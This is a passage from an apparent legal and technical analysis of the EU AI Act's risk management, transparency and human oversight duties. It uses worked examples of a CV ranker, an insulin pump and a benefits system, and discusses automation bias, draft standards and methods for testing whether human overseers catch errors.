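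An overseer who steps in only when alerted spends much less time on the task, but something has to trigger the alert. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, because it may not detect them or may have no mechanism for handing over. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so it could not warn the driver about it, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS's example of a better design is a benefits system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what an applicant declared.

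Reviewing decisions afterwards can reveal patterns that are invisible in individual cases, such as a high refusal rate for single parents. But by then the first families have already been affected, and the review helps them only if someone can still reverse the decision. For this reason, the EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind.

AESIA recommends that a person approve each action a high-risk system takes, even when there are many, and advises against relying on later correction. It calls later correction "human on the loop", a term that more often means watching a system as it runs. It also wants a human to remain in command overall, with ultimate responsibility for the system and for critical decisions.

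This recommendation changes both of AESIA's examples. Its introductory volume describes an aid system that decides by itself and a pump that delivers insulin without waiting for approval. In the oversight guide, an official validates every award and a doctor validates every dose. This makes sense for the aid system, because a family can usually wait another day for a careful decision, but it loses much of the benefit of automating the pump, because blood sugar also changes at night when the doctor is asleep. A dose limit, alarms and a regular review of the logs would probably suit the pump better. Article 14(3) allows this, because it ties oversight to the context of use.

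The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, groups the measures somewhat differently. DIN, the German standards body, sells the August 2026 draft but publishes its table of contents, where CEN/CENELEC list three categories:

- retrospective review measures
- alert-triggered intervention measures
- continuous monitoring measures

Retrospective review covers checking decisions afterwards, and alert-triggered intervention covers stepping in when there is an alert. Continuous monitoring has its own heading, so an operator who watches a screen all day is classified differently from a doctor who is on call. No category is specifically for approving each decision. The closest heading is "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", in the part on remote biometric identification. That part also has a heading on the independence of the reviewers.

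The draft gives "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition" separate headings, which closely follow the wording of Article 14(4). This supports reading them as distinct powers, so a provider that offers only a stop button may not have covered the others.

According to its scope statement, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It has a heading on specifying the measures that deployers carry out, but it is unlikely to specify how many recruiters a deployer such as a supermarket chain should employ.

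### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class, because the system's purpose stays the same. A CV ranker, for example, is still for ranking applicants even if a recruiter confirms the result. If adding a reviewer took a system out of the class, the rules on who that reviewer must be and what she must be able to do would no longer apply to it.

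Human involvement can matter indirectly under the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. The exemption depends on how little the system does, and a provider may cite human involvement as evidence that it does only minor work of the kind covered, such as preparing for an assessment. The Commission's draft treats a tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions as preparatory, but not a tool that recommends an outcome in an individual case. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that, in hiring, the draft would exempt interview schedulers and CV parsers, which extract information from applications, but not tools that rank applicants or score their answers.

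One ground for exemption does mention human review. It covers systems that detect deviations from earlier decisions, such as unusual grading by a teacher, and that are not meant to replace or influence the completed assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that a tool that merely supports a decision can still cause people to defer to it, and that the exemption relies on the provider's own assessment and sets no standards for the reviewer. Article 14, which addresses automation bias, does not fill this gap because it applies only to systems already classed as high-risk. They proposed requiring providers to address automation bias when they claim the exemption.

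The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* partly addresses the objection. Under the draft, "proper" review has to be meaningful and comprehensive, and has to consider everything that went into the original assessment as well as the system's result. The system should also give information about a discrepancy, not merely flag it. But the provider still assesses itself, and the guidelines are only a draft, with comments due by 23 July 2026.

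### Automation bias as a legal concept

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation and elsewhere long before the AI Act. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only one the Act names. Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human.

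Their main criticism concerns what the Act requires and who must do it. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is weaker than a duty to reduce it. A provider might think a sentence in the manual is enough, but a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong score when tired.

The Act also divides responsibility unevenly. Only Article 14 mentions automation bias, and it addresses the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias occurs when the deployer uses the system, and the deployer controls the workload, the training and the choice of overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this imbalance to the Act's origins in product safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer.

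The text partly answers both points. Paragraph 4 exists to implement paragraph 1, which requires oversight to be effective, so awareness that does not affect anyone's decisions should not count. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves favour this reading, and consider it plausible that Article 26(2), read with Article 14, obliges deployers to address the causes of automation bias that they control. An overseer who has never heard of automation bias can hardly have the "necessary" training if the legislator thought the bias important enough to name.

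Article 14(3) also links transparency and oversight. A provider that knows users tend to over-rely on its tool can identify measures for the deployer, such as a limit on the number of cases reviewed per hour, and include them in the instructions for use. Article 26(1) then requires the deployer to follow those instructions. This depends on the provider being willing to tell customers that the tool will save them less time than they expected.

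The Act's modest wording can also be defended. Researchers do not yet know enough about what causes or prevents automation bias in high-risk systems for lawmakers to prescribe a remedy. A strict duty to reduce it could encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious, and an overseer who rejects correct outputs can also harm people. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, preferably on human interaction with AI in general. The draft standard goes beyond awareness, with headings for both "awareness of automation bias" and "testing for automation bias".

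Enforcement is harder because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision rarely proves bias, since the overseer may have had her own reasons for agreeing with the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the timestamps of decisions. For example, a log showing 200 approvals in ten minutes would strongly suggest that the overseer was not assessing each case.

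The right decision may also be unclear. In an example from Langer and colleagues, a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who lets the result stand may have deferred to the tool, or may have reasonably concluded that the numbers were too small to prove anything.

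AESIA's forced errors avoid this difficulty because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. If a recruiter misses eight of ten planted errors, the chain has evidence of over-reliance before any applicant is harmed, and an authority could later ask what the chain did about it. But people may be more alert in a test than in their ordinary work, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

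## How both duties serve risk management

If doctors approve most of the wrong doses planted in a test, an insulin pump whose provider relies on them to catch errors is more dangerous than the provider assumed in its design documents. Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires the provider to act on this finding. Transparency and human oversight are two ways the provider can reduce the risks it finds.

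### A loop that runs for the system's whole life

The wording in the European Commission's *Article 9* describes risk management as a continuous process that covers the system's entire lifecycle. For the CV ranker, one round could look like this:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. One is that it ranks people with career breaks too low.
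2. It estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a retailer that rejects everyone below a score of 50 without opening a CV.
3. It takes measures, for instance by retraining the model and showing a warning next to the affected scores.
4. It tests the tool, at the latest before sale, against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance.
5. It studies data from actual use. If the tool turns out to read military service as unemployment, the provider now has a new known risk, and the next round begins.

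The wording doesn't quite match this loop. Paragraph 2 requires measures only against the risks of intended use, not against misuse or risks that emerge after sale. This should matter little in practice, because a risk that has emerged is a known risk in the next round, and paragraph 5 refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also covers unintentional misuse that results from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, if the instructions tell recruiters to read every CV before rejecting anyone, a tired recruiter who clicks through 300 scores without opening the CVs is misusing the tool in a way the provider could easily have predicted. On this reading, the provider should include automation bias in its own list of risks rather than leave it to the customer.

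Most of these requirements will be familiar to medical device makers. RAPS reports that, according to the EU's coordination group for medical devices, device law and the AI Act both require continuous risk management before and after sale, and Article 9(10) of the Act lets a provider combine the two processes. The Act's main addition is fundamental rights. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, points out that the device standard, ISO 14971, focuses on physical safety, whereas providers must also assess discrimination and privacy intrusions under the Act.

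### Probability, severity and the missing threshold

CEN-CENELEC define risk by the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. One insulin pump might cause a mild drop in blood sugar every week, while another might kill one patient in ten thousand each year. A provider needs some way to compare these risks.

In its risk management guide, AESIA (2025) scores a risk by multiplying its probability (1 to 3) by its impact (1 to 5), so the highest possible score is 15. One example is a tool that recommends employees for promotion. Access to its training data is unrestricted, so a leak of personal data is very likely (3), and the impact would be high (4), which gives a score of 12. The provider had decided beforehand to accept no score above 4, so it adds access controls, which lower the score to 4.

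AESIA acknowledges that the exercise is qualitative and subjective, and multiplying likelihood by impact can also mislead. On this scale, an unlikely death scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a very likely, low-impact harm scores 3 × 2 = 6. A provider that addressed the highest scores first would deal with the low-impact harm before the risk of death.

The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. One provider could let its CV ranker misjudge 2% of applicants with career breaks and a competitor could allow 10%, and both could follow the standard if they had evidence for their criteria. However, providers must take into account the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest research. A provider would therefore struggle to defend an error rate that most of its competitors avoid.

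The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the EU AI Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended, so the provider has to judge the level of risk. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, adds that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and that weighing these harms against a system's benefits takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so the company that wants to sell the product makes that judgement first.

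Teichmann would fill the gap with a principle from safety regulation, under which providers should reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit ("as low as reasonably practicable"). That is sensible, but Article 9(5) is arguably stricter, since it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention cost. If a second blood sensor would double the price of the pump and prevent very few accidents, Teichmann's principle might let the provider leave it out, while a literal reading of Article 9(5) would not. His view has some support in Article 9(4), which refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures.

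Insurance does not address this risk, because a policy would compensate the provider after a lawsuit but leave the dose as dangerous as before. AESIA lists insurance among the usual responses to risk, but notes that it belongs to managing an organisation's own risks, which prEN 18228 excludes from its scope.

The draft standard on risk management is not yet final, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public enquiry on it closed only on 11 November 2026. But the draft already ties risk management to both duties by referring to the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as a source of requirements, so a provider could not follow the risk management standard while ignoring that one.

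### What lies outside the provider's reach

Article 9(3) limits the provider's task to risks it can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The task still covers much of the overseer's situation. The provider of the CV ranker cannot hire more recruiters for the supermarket chain or prevent a manager from punishing people who override scores, but it can state in the instructions how long a careful review takes and design a screen that makes the review quicker.

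Read literally, the limit means that Article 9 would not cover a grave risk that neither design nor information could reduce, so the provider would never have to judge whether that risk was acceptable. Teichmann and VDE both conclude instead that a system whose risk stays unacceptable must not be put on sale or into use. Their view fits better with paragraph 5, which requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable. Paragraph 3 is probably just meant to spare providers from answering for things that only their customers control.

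Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the requirements interact, including those on transparency and oversight. More alarms give a doctor more information, but she may start to ignore them. A persuasive explanation can help a recruiter understand a score and also make her too ready to accept it. Detailed logs of the overseer's decisions make oversight easier to check, but they add to the personal data that the deployer must protect. A provider that considers each article separately could satisfy all of them and still make the system worse.

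It is also unclear whether Article 9 or Article 14 comes last, since each seems to cover the risks that the other leaves. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), which analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, described Article 9 as a backup. The Act is based on the assumption that some risks will remain even if a provider meets the requirements, and Article 9 requires the provider to find and reduce those risks. Article 14(2) gives human oversight nearly the same role, since oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements.

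The puzzle is resolved if Article 9 is the procedure and oversight is one of the measures it can include. The provider first reduces a risk by other means and assesses how much remains. It then assigns an overseer to catch part of the remaining risk and judges whether what is left is acceptable.

### Safer design first, people last

Article 9(5) lists three kinds of measures. Under point (a), providers eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Under point (b), they mitigate and control the risks they cannot eliminate, "where appropriate". Under point (c), they give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. Engineers call this order of preference the hierarchy of risk control.

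VDE holds that Article 9 does not set an order, and that the order comes from standards such as EN 18228, which put inherently safe design first, protective measures second, and user information and training last. VDE is right that the article does not contain the words "in this order", but the conditions attached to its points imply most of that order, since a provider has no reason to turn to point (b) until it knows which risks it could not eliminate under point (a).

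Transparency towards deployers therefore falls under point (c). Because this point comes last, the provider should not rely on a warning for something that it could have fixed. The provider must always give the deployer the instructions for use, even if no extra controls are needed.

Human oversight is harder to place among the steps in Article 9(5), which doesn't mention it. Article 14(1) treats it as a matter of design, and the provider has to build the stop button. But the button doesn't reduce the danger until somebody presses it, so in engineering terms it is a protective control. The role of the doctor who is supposed to press it also belongs partly to the last step, because she can do so only if she has read the instructions and had the training. Oversight is best understood as a control that the provider designs and people operate. The built-in limits in Recital 73 are different because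 they work even if no one is watching.

Product-safety engineers have good reasons to put the least trust in measures that depend on human behaviour. A guard over a saw blade protects every user on every cut, even those who are tired or new to the job, whereas a warning label protects only those who read it, remember it and act on it at the right moment. Behaviour also varies between workplaces and over time, so before sale a provider can measure how well a guard works but only estimate how well people will follow a label.

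The hierarchy has limits, though. Designers can remove only the dangers they have thought of, while an attentive person may notice one that nobody foresaw. The hierarchy also suits pumps better than hiring tools. A small reservoir physically prevents a pump from delivering a huge dose, but no physical limit prevents a CV ranker from producing an unfair ranking, so its provider will have to depend more on information and people.

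Because of this dependence, a provider judging the residual risk may be tempted to assume that an overseer will catch most of the remaining errors, which makes the system look safer at no cost to the provider. Article 9(5) offers some protection by requiring the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. For example, a company that sells to supermarkets cannot assume that statisticians will check the scores. The draft standard on human oversight may go further. The contents page from CEN/CENELEC lists "limitations on residual risk" among the clauses on measures that deployers carry out, which suggests a cap on how much risk a provider may leave to its customers' staff.

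### A faulty blood reading

AESIA introduces human oversight with an example of an accident. A physical fault in the insulin pump corrupts the blood reading, the system proposes a wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. Invented numbers illustrate how each step of the hierarchy can address such an accident.

Suppose the patient's blood sugar is 6 mmol/l (millimoles per litre), the target his doctor set, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 2.5. The damaged sensor reports 16, so the system calculates a dose of (16 − 6) ÷ 2.5 = 4 units. The patient needs none, and 4 units would be enough to lower his blood sugar by 10 when it is only 6. He could lose consciousness or die.

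The first step is to make the design safer. The provider can choose a sensor that gives no reading when it is damaged, instead of a false one, and add a second sensor for comparison. It can also limit any dose based on a single unconfirmed reading to 1 unit. The same fault would then lower the patient's blood sugar from 6 to 3.5, which is too low but can usually be corrected with a glass of juice. The limit would delay full treatment for a patient whose blood sugar really is 16, but a few hours of high blood sugar are normally much less dangerous than a severe low.

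The next step is to set controls. Blood sugar does not rise by 10 in five minutes, so the pump can recognise such a jump as a probable fault, hold the dose and alert the patient and the doctor. A slow drift is harder to detect. If the sensor gradually comes to read 9 when the true value is 6, every reading looks normal and no alert sounds. A doctor might still catch the error because she may know something the pump does not measure, such as that the patient has skipped lunch. She might then wonder why his blood sugar appears high and ask for a finger-prick test before she approves anything.

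But she has to do it before the injection. The draft standard on human oversight has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, on the "reaction timeframe", and on cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. For the pump, a provider would have to treat an afternoon with a doctor on duty and 3 a.m. as separate scenarios. The draft also has a clause on "overload and conflict", which could matter to a doctor supervising 60 pumps.

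The instructions for use then have to cover the risks that remain after design and controls. The hospital needs to know how far the sensor can drift before the pump detects it, when readings are least reliable, how often to replace the sensor, what each alarm means, and when to confirm a reading with a finger-prick test. It also needs to know about the dose limit, or a doctor may think the pump is broken when it delivers 1 unit instead of 4. AESIA adds that training should emphasize new versions, for example when an update changes the timing of injections. It also wants the hospital to train patients, since they are the ones who hear the alarm at night.

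Even with these measures, a patient could sleep through an alarm while a drifting sensor leads to doses that are slightly too high. The provider has to judge whether that risk is acceptable. AESIA recommends a very low tolerance for a system that delivers insulin, so suppose the threshold is 4 on its 15-point scale. The original fault might score 2 for probability and 5 for impact, which multiply to 10. Better sensors and alarms reduce the probability to 1 and the score to 5, which is still too high. More checking cannot reduce the score further, because 1 is the lowest probability on the scale. The dose limit reduces the impact from 5 to 3, which brings the score down to 3, below the threshold.

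The scale is crude, since it gives a 1 both to an accident that happens once in a thousand uses and to one that happens once in a million. Here, however, it leads to a sound decision, because the provider has to make the error less harmful whether or not anybody is watching. If the provider accepts the remaining risk, it must document that risk and, as VDE notes, communicate it in the instructions.

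### How observations return to the provider

The provider tested the pump before sale, but doctors and patients see how it behaves in use. Under Article 26(5) of the Act, the deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so an overdose or a discriminatory ranking could qualify.

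Article 72 places a matching duty on the provider, which must have a system for monitoring its products after sale and must actively collect and analyse data on how they perform throughout their lifetime. The provider then uses the results in the next round of risk management under Article 9(2). Transparency and oversight support each other in this process. Overseers learn from the instructions what to look for, and the provider can use their observations to find what the instructions left out and correct the next version.

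Logs make these observations much more useful. AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. Comparing the two shows where people disagree with the system. If recruiters across 40 companies overruled 3% of low scores in general but 25% of those given to applicants with career breaks, a provider with all the logs could easily see the pattern.

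The route carries only the errors that somebody noticed, which is a serious weakness. A provider that treats overseers' frequent agreement with the system as proof of accuracy could therefore lower its risk estimate because the overseers had missed errors. To avoid this, it needs some independent evidence, such as a second review of a random sample of cases.

Deployers also have reasons not to report problems. A hospital may worry about liability, and the phrase "where relevant" leaves it room to decide that a near miss isn't worth reporting. Article 26(5) does not require overseers to report, so a doctor can correct a strange dose without telling anyone, which protects her patient but doesn't help others. Hospitals can encourage reports by making them quick, ideally with one button on the screen where the doctor changes the dose.

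### The deployer's own assessment of rights

Article 9 binds the provider, who does not know which families live in a given town or how many officials its benefits office employs. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. This duty applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, when they use most kinds of Annex III systems. It also applies to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The administration that runs AESIA's aid system would have to carry out an assessment. The supermarket chain would not, although its CV ranker affects people's livelihoods. The hospital would not either, because the pump is high-risk under Annex I.

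The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must take into account the information the provider supplied under Article 13. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight in line with the instructions for use, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

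The assessment thus puts both duties into one document. The benefits office reads in the provider's instructions that the aid system was trained mostly on data from traditional families. In the assessment, the office names single parents as a group at risk, explains that an official will review every refusal of a single parent's application, and sets up a way to appeal. If the provider had not described the training data, the office might never have thought of single parents and might have assigned its reviewers to other cases.

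The European Commission published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the template as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, developed it with input from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. A draft explanatory notice covers, among other things, how the deployer's assessment relates to the provider's obligations.

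Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has also asked for deployers willing to try the template on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update the information when it changes.

Advice in Europe on how deployers should grade harm to rights differs from AESIA's arithmetic. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a method for EU-funded researchers that uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. This seems better suited to rights than a single total. With an average, a benefits office could offset worse discrimination with better data protection, which would not help a family that was refused aid. The method isn't law, however, and *Fundamental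 Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics advice note for the same audience, states that it is not official EU guidance.

### Testing oversight with people

An assessor can check much of transparency by reading documents, for example to see whether the instructions for use give the accuracy figures. Oversight can look just as sound in the documents, with a stop button, a trained doctor and a signed procedure, but the doctor may still approve the wrong dose.

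Article 9 seems to require providers to test human oversight as well as document it. Under paragraph 6, testing must ensure that a system complies with all the requirements in its section of the Act, including effective human oversight. Under paragraph 8, the provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined in advance. For oversight, this would mean setting a target before the test, such as doctors catching 95% of wrong doses, and then checking whether they meet it. The system's accuracy reveals little about whether a person can oversee it. However, the Act doesn't explicitly require thresholds for oversight, and a provider could argue that they concern only the system's performance.

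Current methods of checking compliance rely mostly on documentation. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into two types of concrete checks. Controls look at processes and safeguards, such as whether a procedure or function exists, while tests measure how a system behaves. All seven checks for human oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over at any time, and another assesses whether operators can supervise the system. Three others concern consent, user preferences and the ability to opt out, which have little to do with the overseer in Article 14.

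Transparency does slightly better, with two tests among its eight checks. Both tests check whether the system produces explanations, for instance by identifying the inputs that mattered most. Neither measures whether a recruiter understands the explanation or makes better decisions because of it. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and they regard controls and tests as complementary. They also tried the list on a real system at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. The manual override check for that system records that engineers and operators can override its decisions, but measuring how often they do so correctly would require a test.

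*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a position paper that reports no experiment, compares two ways to test human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, has learned about over-reliance and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company can tick every box without reducing any risk. In an empirical test, overseers would supervise the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, stepped in when necessary and corrected the errors accurately. Researchers could also compare different screens, explanations or working conditions.

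Such tests need people who know how to run studies with human participants, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. For example, a driver who supervises an automated car has to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter may need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, since a software update or a new overseer could change the result. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

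They suggest combining the two, with an empirical test when the checklist does not give a clear enough result. That would save money, but it may miss the most worrying providers, whose checklists are clear but whose overseers catch nothing. It would make more sense to base the decision on how much the provider relies on the overseer. A provider whose risk assessment assumes that doctors will catch nine wrong doses out of ten should have to test that assumption as it would test a sensor. If a fixed dose limit provides most of the protection, a checklist may be enough.

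AESIA's planted errors are a practical way to run such a test, and the draft standard on oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, but small tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If doctors catch all of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. A single clinic could hardly manage that, but a provider with 50 hospitals as customers could pool their results, as long as the doctors work under similar conditions.

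## Where the two duties overlap and where they differ

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, on transparency and human oversight, overlap more than their titles suggest, but providers still need to distinguish the two duties to know what to fix. Suppose a test plants wrong doses from a drug pump and doctors miss half of them. The provider would need to fix the instructions if the doctors didn't know when the pump's readings are unreliable, or the controls if they knew but had no way to hold the dose in time.

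### Facts that serve both duties

Article 13(3)(d), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures. This matters most for measures that the deployer carries out, such as a second recruiter's weekly check of rejected applications. The provider can't do that check itself, so its main contribution is to describe it well. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) likewise treats the instructions as how a provider enables deployers to do their part of the oversight.

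Article 13(1) also links the two duties, because it requires enough transparency for the provider and the deployer to meet their obligations under Section 3. Under that section, the deployer must assign oversight to a competent person, and the provider must make sure that the system complies with Article 14. The transparency required therefore depends partly on how the oversight works. For example, an official who approves every refusal of aid needs information about the family concerned, while a colleague who reviews a month of refusals needs approval rates for each type of family.

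Article 14 refers back to the same information. Under paragraph 4, in the European Commission's text, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations (point a) and interpret its output correctly (point c). The following facts from the instructions for use serve both duties:

- **Expected accuracy:** an overseer cannot recognise an error rate of 12% as abnormal unless she knows that the provider expected 5%.
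- **Circumstances that create risks:** these tell her when not to use the system at all.
- **Performance for particular groups:** this shows her which cases to check most closely.
- **Requirements for input data:** with these she can spot a case that the system was never meant to handle.
- **Explanation features and guidance on interpreting output:** she needs both to read a score correctly.
- **Planned changes:** these help her distinguish an update from a malfunction.
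- **The oversight measures themselves:** she has to know how to override or stop the system, and what happens when she does.
- **How to read the logs:** they reveal patterns that no single case would show.

The remaining items, such as hardware requirements and the provider's contact details, matter more to the deployer's IT department than to an overseer, who may still need the contact details to report a fault.

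Because of this overlap, a provider that leaves out the accuracy figures breaches Article 13 and probably Article 14 as well, since the overseer cannot understand the system's limitations without them. But Article 13 requires information that deployers can understand, while Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the overseers themselves understand it. A warning about career breaks on page 48 of a clear manual might be enough for Article 13, but perhaps not for Article 14 if the provider could easily have shown it next to the score.

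Article 14(4)(c) also has a qualification that could weaken it. Overseers must be able to interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". If no tool can explain a model, its provider might argue that overseers need to interpret less. Article 13(1) is a good answer because it requires output that deployers can interpret, whatever tools exist.

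The overlap ends at points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), which cover overruling and stopping the system, because instructions that explain how to reverse a decision don't give anyone the power to do it.

### Knowledge and the power to act

| | Transparency towards deployers (Article 13) | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Knowledge of how the system works, where it fails and what its output means | Power to question, overrule and stop the system |
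| Who must act | The provider | The provider builds the means, the deployer appoints and supports the overseer, and the overseer intervenes |
| Who benefits | The deployer and its staff directly, affected persons indirectly | Affected persons, when an overseer prevents or corrects an error |
| When it operates | Mostly before use, when staff read the instructions, but also during use if the screen shows explanations or warnings | During use, and afterwards if someone can still reverse the result |
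| What proves it | Complete and correct instructions, and readers who understand them | Logs of interventions, tests with planted errors, and records of training and workload |
| How it typically fails | The information is missing, too general or never reaches the overseer | The overseer approves everything, or lacks the time or authority to do otherwise |

Much of the evidence on oversight concerns things that did not happen, such as a recruiter never changing a score. The draft CEN/CENELEC standard on logging could help capture this evidence, because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. A log could then record, for example, an alert that nobody answered.

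Some measures serve both duties. A warning beside a score, for example, informs the recruiter and prompts her to step in. When harm occurs, the problem is oversight if even an overseer who knew everything about the system could not have prevented it. The problem is transparency if an overseer with full power to intervene could not have prevented the harm because she would not have noticed the error. The maximum fine is the same for both, so the distinction matters mainly for deciding who has to fix what.

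### Good instructions, but no power to overrule

Suppose the CV ranker has excellent instructions, which include error rates for every group and a warning about career breaks, and the recruiter has read them. But head office requires her to interview the tool's top ten applicants and nobody else. She can see that a strong candidate is in 40th place, but she has no power to interview them.

The provider has complied with Article 13. If the software lets the recruiter change the list and only head office's rule stops her, the chain has breached Article 26(2), because its overseer has no authority. If the software does not let her change the list, the provider has breached Article 14(4)(d). More transparency would not fix either breach, since a better explanation would only make the recruiter more certain that the tool was wrong. It might persuade the chain to stop using the tool, but probably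 too late to help the candidate in 40th place.

A ban on overruling the system can be lawful, because the abilities in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". When a safety system stops a lift because a cable is worn, it makes sense that the receptionist can't restart it, since a wrong override could kill people and a false alarm only makes them take the stairs. A similar argument is hard to make for the hiring tool, where a wrong override usually means the chain holds one unnecessary interview.

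### A stop button on an opaque system

Suppose an insulin pump has a button that halts it safely, but the provider has not disclosed how often the pump proposes a wrong dose, when its readings are unreliable or what its display means. The provider has breached Article 13, and it has also breached Article 14 because the button meets only Article 14(4)(e) and the doctor cannot understand the pump's limitations or interpret its output.

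Giving the doctor more power, or adding a second doctor with her own stop button, would hardly help. Suppose the pump proposes 10,000 doses, of which 100 are wrong, and the doctor cannot tell which. If she stops 500 doses at random, she will on average stop 5 wrong doses and 495 right ones.

An emergency stop button lets the hospital switch off every pump once patients start to fall ill, which limits how long a failure lasts. But it is a poor way to catch individual errors before they do harm.

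Under Schnurr's interpretation of Article 13, the provider could fix the breach by disclosing the missing facts, without replacing the model with an interpretable one.

### Authority without error rates

In a third company, the recruiter may change any ranking and understands what the scores mean, but nobody has told her how often the tool is wrong. If the provider left the error rate out of the instructions, it has breached Article 13(3)(b)(ii) and probably Article 14(4)(a). If the instructions include the error rate but the company never gave it to her, the company has probably failed to train her properly under Article 26(2).

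Suppose the tool has rejected 200 applicants, 30 of whom have career breaks. Of those 30 rejections, 6 (20%) are wrong, as are about 7 (4%) of the other 170. The recruiter has time to reread 30 CVs. If she doesn't know the error rates and picks CVs at random, she will find about 2 of the 13 wrong rejections. If she knows the rates, she can reread the 30 CVs with career breaks and find 6, assuming she recognises wrong rejections.

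More authority would not help, because she already has all she needs. More time would be enough, since she could reread all 200 CVs, but the tool would then save her little work. She might also learn the tool's weak points from her own corrections, but that would take several months, and she would learn only from the errors she noticed.

### A notice, but nobody who can change the result

A family receives a letter saying that an AI system assessed its application for aid and that the application was rejected. The letter gives a phone number, but the staff who answer can only read out the decision.

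This may not breach either duty. The letter gives the notice that Article 26(11) requires. Articles 13 and 14 concern what deployers know and what overseers can do, and neither entitles the family to speak to the overseer. If an official in another office checks refusals and can reverse them, the administration may have complied with Article 26(2) even though the family will never reach her. The administration breaches the oversight rules only if nobody can reverse the refusal.

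More transparency would not be enough. With an explanation under Article 86, the family would know what to argue but would still have nobody to hear the argument. A complaint under Article 85 goes to an authority that enforces the AI Act and does not award aid. More oversight inside the administration might correct the error by chance, but the overseer would still lack facts that only the family knows, such as the existence of a dependent relative whom the system overlooked.

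The family needs a way to reach somebody with authority over the decision. The Act comes closest to providing this in Article 27, which requires a public administration to describe its complaint arrangements in its fundamental rights impact assessment. The supermarket chain doesn't have to carry out such an assessment, so its rejected applicants depend on other laws for a human review.

### How many requirements address AI-specific risks

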